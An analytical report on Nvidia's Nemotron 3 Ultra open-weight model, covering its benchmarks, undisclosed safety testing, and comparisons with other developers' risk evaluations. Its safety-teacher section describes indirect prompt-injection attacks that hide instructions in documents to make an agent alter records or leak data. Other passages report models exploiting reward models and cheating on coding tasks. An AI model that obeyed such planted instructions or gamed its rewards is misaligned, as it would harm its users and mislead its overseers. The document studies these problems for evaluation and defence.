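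The method transferred some skills better than others, so a teacher's skill does not reliably predict that of the released model. Nvidia measured how much of the gap between Ultra and each teacher the training closed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Ultra rose from 25.6% to 26.7%, closing only 17% of the gap to its teacher's 32.1%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Ultra overtook its teacher.

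### Ultra's scores and its place among open models

The table compares Ultra with three other open-weight models, all from Chinese companies: Z.ai's GLM-5.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The scores come from the later version of Nvidia's report and are percentages unless marked otherwise.

| Benchmark | Subject | Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
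| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 70.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| PinchBench | Agent tasks | 90.0 | 81.2 | 90.2 | 86.6 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.4 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 40.5 |
| IOI 2025 (out of 600) | Competition programming | 570 | 456.5 | 585 | 441.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 87.0 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
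| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 34.8 | 28.5 |
| OmniScience | Avoiding invented answers | 78.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 7.4 |

Ultra was a strong open model but not the strongest. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on seven of the eight tests, though only narrowly on PinchBench. Ultra's programming score would have placed it between the second and third human contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its best relative result was on OmniScience, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

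The June version of the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* report gave Ultra a score of 71.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, which placed it second among the four models compared, ahead of Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5. In the later version, Nvidia lowered Ultra's score slightly and raised the others by several points, which moved Ultra to last place.

Ultra's GPQA score may also exaggerate how well it handles unfamiliar scientific problems, because Nvidia trained it on similar questions. Nvidia modelled these questions on public benchmarks, using only the benchmarks' training portions. In one trial on an earlier Nemotron model, training on such questions raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9%.

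Kimi K2.6's weights were already public, so its lead supports the defence that the release added little risk, as with Nemotron-4 340B. But the comparison mostly covers programming, agent tasks and exam questions, and the models could rank differently on virology or network intrusion.

Ultra's speed also complicates the defence, because a slightly weaker model may be more useful to an attacker if it allows many more attempts for the same money. In Nvidia's tests, Ultra produced long answers 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on the same Nvidia hardware. Extra attempts help most when success is easy to check, as it is when an exploit either works or fails.

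### What the benchmarks leave out

Nvidia's main results table covers agent tasks, reasoning and knowledge, conversation, long documents and languages. It has no benchmark of CBRN knowledge, offensive cyber skill or safety, and there are none in the other post-training results or in the report's sections on pretraining, quantization and inference. Nvidia refers readers to an appendix for more detail on how it ran its evaluations.

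Several of the published results bear indirectly on severe risks. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench involve long sequences of unaided actions, so the scores are partial evidence about autonomy. In training, Nvidia let the software-engineering teacher model take up to 200 turns on one problem and gave the command-line teacher model tasks that could last an hour. It also built about 100,000 examples of writing, repairing and speeding up programs for its own chips, a skill used in AI research. In its launch post, Nvidia demonstrates an "autoresearch" agent running on Ultra. None of this measures whether the model could copy itself or evade oversight.

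The cyber evidence is thinner, although Nvidia's developer site lists IT security among the uses that suit Ultra. Defending a network requires knowledge of how attackers work. The post-training data includes an in-house dataset that Nvidia calls "Synthetic Malicious Code and Agentic Security". Nvidia does not explain in the card whether the examples teach the model to refuse requests for malware, to recognise malware or to do something else, though refusal or recognition seems most likely. Whatever the dataset's purpose, a cyber test would show how much the model could help an attacker.

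Chemistry raises the same problem. Nvidia trained Ultra on several chemistry datasets, some derived from ChEMBL and ZINC, two large public databases of molecules used in drug research. In its risk policy, Nvidia had suggested adapting a chemistry benchmark to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds. With so much chemistry in its training, Ultra is the obvious candidate for that check, but neither the body of the report nor the card includes a result from it.

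Nvidia did report that its models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model used in training as they became larger and more capable, a problem that frontier labs treat as a matter of oversight. Nvidia responded by building a larger reward model. To prevent the software-engineering teacher model from cheating, it also deleted the later versions of each project, which contained the correct fix, and blocked the commands that could have downloaded them. These measures are sensible, but Nvidia did not publish how often the finished model cheats when it has the opportunity.

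Nvidia tested other capabilities carefully, so a lack of testing skill does not explain the gaps. It kept PinchBench and one other benchmark untouched until the final model was ready and ran each only once, so it could not tune the model to them. For Olympiad mathematics, it had Ultra write 128 proofs for each problem, then check and refine them over many rounds, which drew out far more of the model's ability than a single attempt would. Expert human graders gave Ultra 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 116 out of 120 on the Putnam, an American university competition. The same approach would suit a test of weapons chemistry or hacking.

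Nvidia may also have run tests without reporting the results. The card lists KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes programs for graphics chips, among Nvidia's evaluation tools, but neither the card nor the body of the report gives a KernelBench score. If Nvidia tested a skill so close to its own business and left out the result, it could have done the same with a test for weapons knowledge.

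### The agentic safety teacher

One of the specialised teachers is for safety, and Nvidia trained it to resist indirect prompt injection. For example, a doctor might ask an agent to summarise a patient's notes after somebody has added a line telling the agent to change the patient's prescription. A vulnerable agent would treat the line as an instruction and make the change.

Nvidia built its training tasks on this pattern. In each one, a user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to open a document, such as a patient's chart, a product description, a CV or a support ticket. The document contains a hidden instruction to use a second, more sensitive tool, which the agent does not need for the user's task. The attacks fall into four categories:

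- **Unauthorised actions**, which the user never asked for.
- **Data modification**, such as changing a record.
- **Denial of service**, which makes a system or its data unavailable.
- **Data exfiltration**, which sends private information to an outsider.

Nvidia had Super rewrite each hidden instruction until Nano obeyed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. A simple program then checked the tool-use log of the model in training. It counted an attack as resisted if the model did not use the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen details. Because the program does not have to interpret text, it avoids the errors of a classifier that does.

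The rule is clear but narrow. Under it, an agent that used the forbidden tool with slightly different details would pass. The attacks may also have been too easy, because they were designed for Nano, a much smaller model than Ultra. A real attacker can download Ultra and refine an attack against the same model a company uses, and that attack is harder to resist than one designed for Nano.

This training protects the agent's user from third parties by making the agent more resistant to hidden instructions. Dangerous-capability tests concern a user who is the attacker. Such a user can ask for help with a pathogen directly, and a model that resisted every hidden instruction could still be very good at hacking. Poor resistance would matter for security, since an attacker could use a company's own agent against it, but it would provide little evidence about the most harm the model could help someone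 do.

The body of the report does not give a rate of resistance to prompt injection for either the teacher or Ultra. It shows how well Ultra learned from its teachers on eleven benchmarks, none of which involves prompt injection. Since Ultra learned some skills well and others poorly, readers cannot assume that it acquired the teacher's resistance. Nvidia had the test tasks and an automatic judge, so publishing a rate before and after this training would have taken almost no extra work.

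### The outside models that taught Ultra

Nvidia's specialised teacher models were versions of Ultra, but other companies' models generated much of the training data for both Ultra and these teachers. The table combines details from Nvidia's technical report and model card.

| Models | Developer | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V3, V3.2 and V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Command-line work, mathematical solutions and proofs, scientific reasoning, translation |
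| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Competition programming, web research, grading other models' answers, some safety examples |
| Qwen3 models | Alibaba | Factual, legal and ethical questions for pretraining, software repair |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Conversations, difficult web searches |
| MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5 | MiniMax | Web searches, software repair |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Science questions and reasoning, command-line work, tool use |

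DeepSeek's contribution was largest in science and mathematics. DeepSeek V3.2 and a variant produced 3.7 million worked answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered the science problems that made up more than half of the fine-tuning data for Nvidia's reasoning teacher, making several attempts at each problem and more at the hard ones. The model gpt-oss-120b then graded the attempts. The teacher scored 88.5% on GPQA, compared with 89.1% for V4-Pro.

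Closed models played a smaller part. The card names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the source of some mathematics data and links Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to search data from another company. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet filtered examples of chip-design code. For the office-work teacher, Nvidia writes only that "a strong model" demonstrated the tasks. For many datasets, it lists the model as "Undisclosed".

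Even so, this disclosure is much better than that of the Llama-Nemotron Ultra card, which omitted DeepSeek-R1. A reader can now trace most of Nemotron 3 Ultra's skills to a named source.

Nvidia found that some teacher models occasionally wrote text that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed those examples with keyword filters. It also used a small content-safety classifier to exclude harmful material from the training data. Neither step would catch a sound explanation of a difficult laboratory procedure, because it would look like good science. If a teacher had hazardous skills of this kind, it could therefore have passed some of them on to Ultra.

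### The model card's safety fields

In the "Explainability" part of the card, Nvidia gives nearly the same warning about jailbreaks and prompt injection as it gave for Llama-Nemotron Ultra in 2025. It adds that without effective security controls, the consequences in an agent could include "remote code execution". For example, an agent might open a web page containing a hidden command, mistake the command for part of its task and run it.

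The agentic safety teacher, which Nvidia built after the first warning, should have reduced the danger, but customers have no figure for how much. In the launch post, Nvidia recommends OpenShell, a secure environment for running agents, and offers Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a separate filter that covers 23 categories of unsafe content in 12 languages. Both can help a company protect itself, but neither protects against someone who downloads Ultra to misuse it.

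The rest of the card contains little evidence about safety. The table compares it with the evaluations that Nvidia discusses in its risk policy.

| Evaluation in the risk policy | What Ultra's card contains |
|---|---|
| garak, the "highest-priority assessment" before release | Not mentioned |
| Human red teaming | Not mentioned |
| Stress tests in extreme scenarios | Not mentioned |
| WMDP, for hazardous knowledge | Not mentioned |
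| BBQ, for biased answers | Named as the bias measure, no score |
| Scores for individual hazards | None |

In the "Safety & Security" part, Nvidia adds that it evaluated content safety with two datasets, one of them an internal dataset on minority sexuality, but it gives no results for either. In another field, it confirms that Ultra has met "prescribed NVIDIA quality standards" without identifying them. Parts of the card look like template text. The card lists people who work with "image content" among the intended users, though Ultra handles only text, and marks life-critical impact as "Not Applicable", though Nvidia recommends the model for high-stakes analysis.

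Ultra's card therefore lacks the risk-evaluation data that Nvidia promised in its policy, unless Nvidia considered none of it relevant. The most surprising omission is garak, because it takes little effort to run. Nvidia may well have run it on Ultra and left the results out of the card.

By this measure, Nvidia's disclosure has worsened. For Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, it published a chart of unsafe answers and frankly described the model's weakness to jailbreaks. For Ultra, it describes the safety training in more detail but reports no results in the body of the report or in the model card, so customers know less about whether the training worked.

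### Ultra under Nvidia's own scoring

Nvidia's policy requires staff to score each product from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and the highest score decides how much review it needs. The card gives no score for Ultra. The table is an outsider's reading that applies the policy's published examples to Nvidia's public descriptions of the model. Nvidia's staff may have scored Ultra differently.

| Criterion | How Nvidia describes Ultra | Closest examples in the policy | Score |
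|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | General-purpose, including customer service, supply chains and IT security | No intended industry (1); defence and security (4) | 1 to 4 |
| Capabilities | Coding, science, planning, web research, use of tools | Many distinct capabilities (4); many undefined capabilities (5) | 4 or 5 |
| Autonomy | "Ideal for long-running autonomous agentic tasks" | Autonomous agent with human oversight (4) or without user approval (5) | 4 or 5 |

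The first row hardly matters, because the other two already bring the overall score to at least 4. The policy then requires a detailed assessment and approval from the head of a business unit, or from an independent committee if the score is 5. For a downloadable model, 5 seems the better autonomy score, since Nvidia cannot make users approve an agent's actions.

The policy's wording allows a much lower score for Ultra. The card gives Ultra's intended task as "Text generation, reasoning, and chat", and text generation is one of the policy's examples of a 2. If an assessor relied on that line and treated Ultra as a chatbot that only answers requests, the overall score would be 2 and engineers would only have to document their results. That would be a poor assessment of a model that Nvidia sells for running agents.

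If Nvidia scored Ultra at 4 or 5 and followed its policy, it has a detailed assessment of the model's hazards. Nvidia could publish a short summary of the hazards it considered and the tests it ran, rather than the whole document, and customers would still learn far more than they do from the current card.

The policy automatically gives any frontier model a 5, so it matters whether Ultra is one. Nvidia calls Ultra "frontier-scale" in the card and advertises "frontier reasoning" and "frontier accuracy" in the launch post, but it says in the policy that it is not currently developing frontier models. These statements can be reconciled. The policy dates from August 2025, and the card dates Ultra's development from December 2025 to April 2026. The marketing also uses "frontier" to describe size and quality, whereas the policy counts a model as frontier only if it exceeds the most advanced models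 in existence, and Ultra trailed Kimi K2.6 on most tests.

For the same reason, Ultra probably falls outside the Seoul commitments. The 2023 White House commitments, however, use the company's own previous best model as the benchmark, and Nvidia calls Ultra "our most capable model yet". If Nvidia still considers itself bound by them, it should have tested Ultra for the national-security risks relevant to the model's abilities and published what it responsibly could.

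### Nemotron 3.5 and later releases

Nvidia has since expanded the family quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) covered the new agent models on 15 October. The following week, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presented Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt as part of a range that also includes models for biology, robotics and quantum computing. Briski pitches the models to European organisations as ones they can customise with their own data and run on infrastructure they control.

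Scale AI's safeguard scores for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are the clearest addition to the public evidence, but they do not provide the missing information on dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether Nvidia's own disclosure has improved for Bolt and Super VL. That depends on their model cards and technical reports, since launch announcements do not reliably show what a company tested.

Super VL makes the question more pressing because it is the basis of November's chemistry package, Nemotron for Science. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), early users include Argonne, a US national laboratory, and several biotechnology companies. One of them, Lila Sciences, trained the model further to design recipes for quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals. Its version reached 61% accuracy, outperforming OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and cost much less to run.

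An outside team further trained an open Nemotron model, which then outperformed one of the world's most capable closed models at a chemical design problem involving quantum dots. This is one narrow task, and quantum dots are fairly harmless. But a hazard test on the original Super VL would have missed that kind of improvement unless it included fine-tuning.

The next release, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, may need less scrutiny. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Plans to Release Eight-Billion-Parameter Decision Model in Mid-December* (2026) describes it as a small model that sorts documents, chooses tools and passes difficult requests to a larger model or a person. Hintze reports that Nvidia also plans to release Model Risk Bench in mid-December. If it includes tests of offensive cyber skill, Nvidia could run them on Ultra and Super VL and publish the scores before Nemotron 4 arrives in early 2027.

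## What other open-weight developers report

Closed labs can monitor their models after release and withdraw them, so their system cards may be an unfair standard for Nvidia. Like Nvidia, other companies that publish weights cannot recall them, and these companies differ greatly in what they disclose. OpenAI trained an open model to be as dangerous as it could make it, then published the results. Reflection AI, a start-up, published tests covering biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. DeepSeek's model card for its V4 models contains no safety results. On dangerous capabilities, Nvidia's disclosure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is much closer to DeepSeek's than to OpenAI's or Reflection AI's.

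### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active, and Nvidia later used it to help train Nemotron 3 Ultra. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tested it. They object that open-weight developers had usually estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would retrain it first. OpenAI therefore retrained its model as such an attacker might and tested the result.

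The imagined attacker is technically skilled, has good training infrastructure, and can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, so it was probably better equipped than most real attackers.

OpenAI first made a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and found that its general ability was intact. It then trained one version further for biology, using a web browser and questions that included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained another for hacking, using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release these versions.

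OpenAI did not make a version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. OpenAI ran only ordinary tests for this category. In one, models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, and the gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini, a small closed model.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see whether the release would give attackers something new.

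### What the tests found

The retrained model had extensive knowledge of biology but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Human baseline | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
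| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above |
| Errors in published procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

On the long questions, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, the same weights could beat the expert baseline, so a reader who saw only the first score would wrongly conclude that the model was harmless. Nvidia published no comparable pair of scores for any of its main Nemotron releases.

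The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio ran four more tests and found the retrained model roughly equal to o3 on average. It was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, even when the DeepSeek model could browse the web. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI tested those itself. OpenAI found that no single open model led consistently, and that on most tests at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

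Retraining for cyberattacks achieved very little. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

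The cyber result has become outdated faster than the biology one. OpenAI ran the model as an agent with fairly simple software, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better software could raise the scores. People keep building new tools around a model after its weights are released, so a worst-case estimate reflects only the methods available when the developer made it.

OpenAI also took the common precaution of filtering hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, and it roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. It found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which was about as capable in general but had not had the same reduction. A developer that relies on this kind of filtering should test whether it worked.

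### The outside review and the decision to release

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an independent expert, to criticise its methods before release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and trained the biology version more on finding errors.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth, that OpenAI publish clear criteria for calling a model High, partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far below High either model was.

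The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for its public account. METR removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR also notes that the threat model excluded a realistic case, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the retraining. The omission would matter even more for Nemotron, because Nvidia encourages scientific companies to retrain it.

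OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also decided that the release was unlikely to advance the most dangerous biological abilities of open models by much, and published the weights. The decision was reasonable given the evidence, although OpenAI was judging its own product against thresholds that nobody else could see.

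The gpt-oss card is also more informative than Nvidia's on ordinary safety. On BBQ, the bias test for which Nvidia gave no score, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b was 87% accurate on ambiguous questions and 90% on the others. OpenAI also published unfavorable results, including some that could help a company choose a model for customer service. When users tried to extract the hidden instructions a business had given the model, gpt-oss-120b resisted 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini.

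### Reflection AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai

Few companies have OpenAI's experience or staff, so Reflection AI is a better comparison in that respect. It released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as backed by Nvidia. Beam is close to Ultra in total size, with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

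Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a safety chapter of about 40 pages, with separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and offensive cyber skill. The loss-of-control section covers autonomy, which Nvidia's risk policy leaves out of its list of hazards. Reflection AI ran a small uplift trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot AI. It also had outside firms test Beam before release. Irregular tested its cyber ability, and Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI models, tested its resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions and its tendency to cheat on tasks.

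Reflection AI also reports that Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged across types of harm and turns of conversation. These figures measure safeguards, and Reflection AI publishes them alongside separate sections on weapons and cyberattacks, which makes it harder to confuse the two kinds of evidence.

Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested, included Nemotron 3 Ultra in its biology tests as a comparison model, alongside Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its report, rather than one from Nvidia, is therefore the place to start for anyone who wants to know how Ultra performs on such tests. The comparison came months after Nvidia released Ultra, so it could not have informed the decision to release it. Reflection AI also had a reason to choose tests on which Beam looked safe beside its rivals, although it had no obvious reason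 to measure Ultra unfairly.

The Chinese developers whose models Nvidia used for comparison or training are harder to assess. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered many of the science problems used to train one of Ultra's teachers, has 1.6 trillion parameters. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and sources of training data, and explains at some length how it removes personal information from that data. DeepSeek does not report any test of content safety, safeguards or dangerous capabilities in the card, so it answers none of the six questions about domains, methods, elicitation, results, thresholds and testers there.

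DeepSeek's longer technical report has headings for standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents, but none for safety. The missing heading is weaker evidence than the card, because DeepSeek (2026) could have put safety material under another heading, as Nvidia did.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, on 16 June 2026. According to the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Z.ai published coding results for the model but none on cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking. GLM-5.1's documents could differ. The omissions by DeepSeek and Z.ai also don't show what Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba for Qwen 3.5, so a reader has to check what those developers published.

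### What government testers found

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. The table gives CAISI's cyber scores for them in percent, with three closed models for comparison.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | – | 32 (estimated) |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
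| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of them.

CAISI also combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, using a method from school testing. It assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

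Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), DeepSeek's odds would be about 0.64 to 1, or a success rate of about 39%.

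CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and some were not public. The difference is also a reason to be cautious about using a developer's chosen benchmarks, including Nvidia's, to compare a model with its rivals.

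Neither CAISI evaluation measured whether a model could help make a biological weapon. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro general science questions and GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this evaluation tested safeguards.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. A test based only on obviously criminal requests would have made its cyber safeguards look much stronger.

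Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models for cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares their performance with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

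AISI also tested the models on the 32-step simulated company network, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, in April. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

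The open models were also much cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repetition would help only if the model had some chance of success.

None of these evaluations includes a score for a Nemotron model. AISI chose its two open models because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out, and Ultra was not an obvious candidate. A model like Ultra, which is good but not the best, can be widely used without ever becoming a priority for government testers. As of early December 2026, there is no known CBRN, cyber or autonomy result for any Nemotron model from a government institute, Gray Swan or an academic group. Apart from Reflection AI's biology comparison, the known outside results measure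 safeguards.

### If better open models already exist

The best defence of releasing Ultra without publishing dangerous-capability tests is that it was not the strongest open model. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Ultra scored about 48 on an index of ten tests of economically useful work, while Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. An attacker who wants a capable model without monitoring can download Kimi. Withholding Ultra would have deprived everyone else of a fast, well-documented model without hindering that attacker.

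This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. OpenAI gave it more weight for gpt-oss than for its closed models, since a developer can do so little about an open model after release. A simple way to express it for any one task is:

Added capability = new model's score − best existing open model's score, or zero if the difference is negative

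The formula has to apply to each dangerous task separately. Suppose Kimi is better than Ultra at 19 tasks, but Ultra scores 35% on virology troubleshooting and Kimi scores 30% (these numbers are invented). Kimi would have the higher score on any average, but Ultra's release would have added five points of virology skill. Neither a general index nor Nvidia's own comparison can rule this out.

The defence of Ultra is still fairly strong for cyberattacks. Hacking depends heavily on coding and on persistence at long tasks, which Nvidia did measure, and Ultra trailed Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on both command-line work and software repair. GLM-5.2 came out in the same month as Ultra. It scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified when CAISI tested it, with a set-up that tends to produce lower scores than other testers get, while Nvidia reported 70.7% for Ultra. Any cyber advantage that Ultra gave attackers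 was probably small and brief. The published scores support the defence much less in biology, where practical laboratory knowledge may not correlate with coding ability.

The usual objection to justifying a release by comparison with existing models is that it assumes somebody tested those models. If Nvidia justifies Ultra by pointing to Kimi, and the next developer justifies its model by pointing to Ultra, a series of releases can depend on a test that nobody ran. DeepSeek's card has no information about how dangerous V4 Pro is, so calling another model "no more dangerous than DeepSeek V4 Pro" is not very reassuring.

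The reply is right about absolute risk but overstates the problem for marginal risk. A developer doesn't need its rivals' test results, because it can download their models and run the same test on all of them. OpenAI did this with three open models, and Reflection AI did it with several, including Nvidia's. Nvidia had already compared Ultra with rival models on ordinary benchmarks, so adding a set of virology questions and a hacking test would have taken little extra work and provided evidence to test a plausible assumption.

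OpenAI's comparison was not entirely fair. It retrained gpt-oss for biology and gave it a browser, but it did not retrain the rival models because it lacked the capacity to do so for all of them. Their worst-case abilities were therefore probably higher than their scores suggest. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. It would be more worrying if a developer retrained the rival models but not its own, which would understate the relative danger of its own model.

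The best comparison would be a human uplift trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials as the most direct way to measure marginal uplift, though it considers the whole field of evaluation immature. Meta's trial of Llama 3.1 compared the model with the internet alone, which made sense in 2024. Now that strong open models are freely available, the control group should also have one, as in Reflection AI's trial with Kimi K3.

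Test scores also don't measure some of what a release adds. Wallace and colleagues mention how easily people can retrain or run a model and how often it invents facts. Ultra's speed and its published training data and recipes help honest users but could also make it more attractive to an attacker than its scores suggest.

A more serious problem is that small increases add up. If each new open model is only three points better than the last on a dangerous task, every developer can truthfully describe its contribution as small, but after ten releases the public has a model that is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and conclude that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

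The baseline can change even during a single assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss outperformed it on SecureBio's tests. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, gpt-oss no longer looked like much of an advance, although it was no safer than before.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss can't substitute for tests of Ultra either, because gpt-oss-120b is much weaker. It has the most thorough published worst-case study of any open model, but it scored only 33.3 on the index on which Ultra scored about 48. Stronger open models have appeared since. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, in October and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Such releases make it easier to argue that Ultra adds little risk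 today, but they don't show what Nvidia knew about that risk when it made the weights public in June.

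## Who is responsible for testing a model built on another's

In the model card for Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and leaves checks on fitness and unforeseen misuse to the developers who download the model. Nvidia says it has established "policies and practices" and provides an address for reporting security flaws.

In the newer card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia tells companies that build the model into a product to do additional testing with data from their own use. It tells them to follow the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing.

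This is sensible advice for a hospital that wants an agent to summarise patients' notes. The hospital would test the agent on notes, but would have no reason to test whether the model can troubleshoot a virus culture. Nvidia's statement on shared responsibility doesn't mention the companies that train base models or teacher models, so it doesn't make anyone clearly responsible for measuring, before release, how much the finished model could help an attacker.

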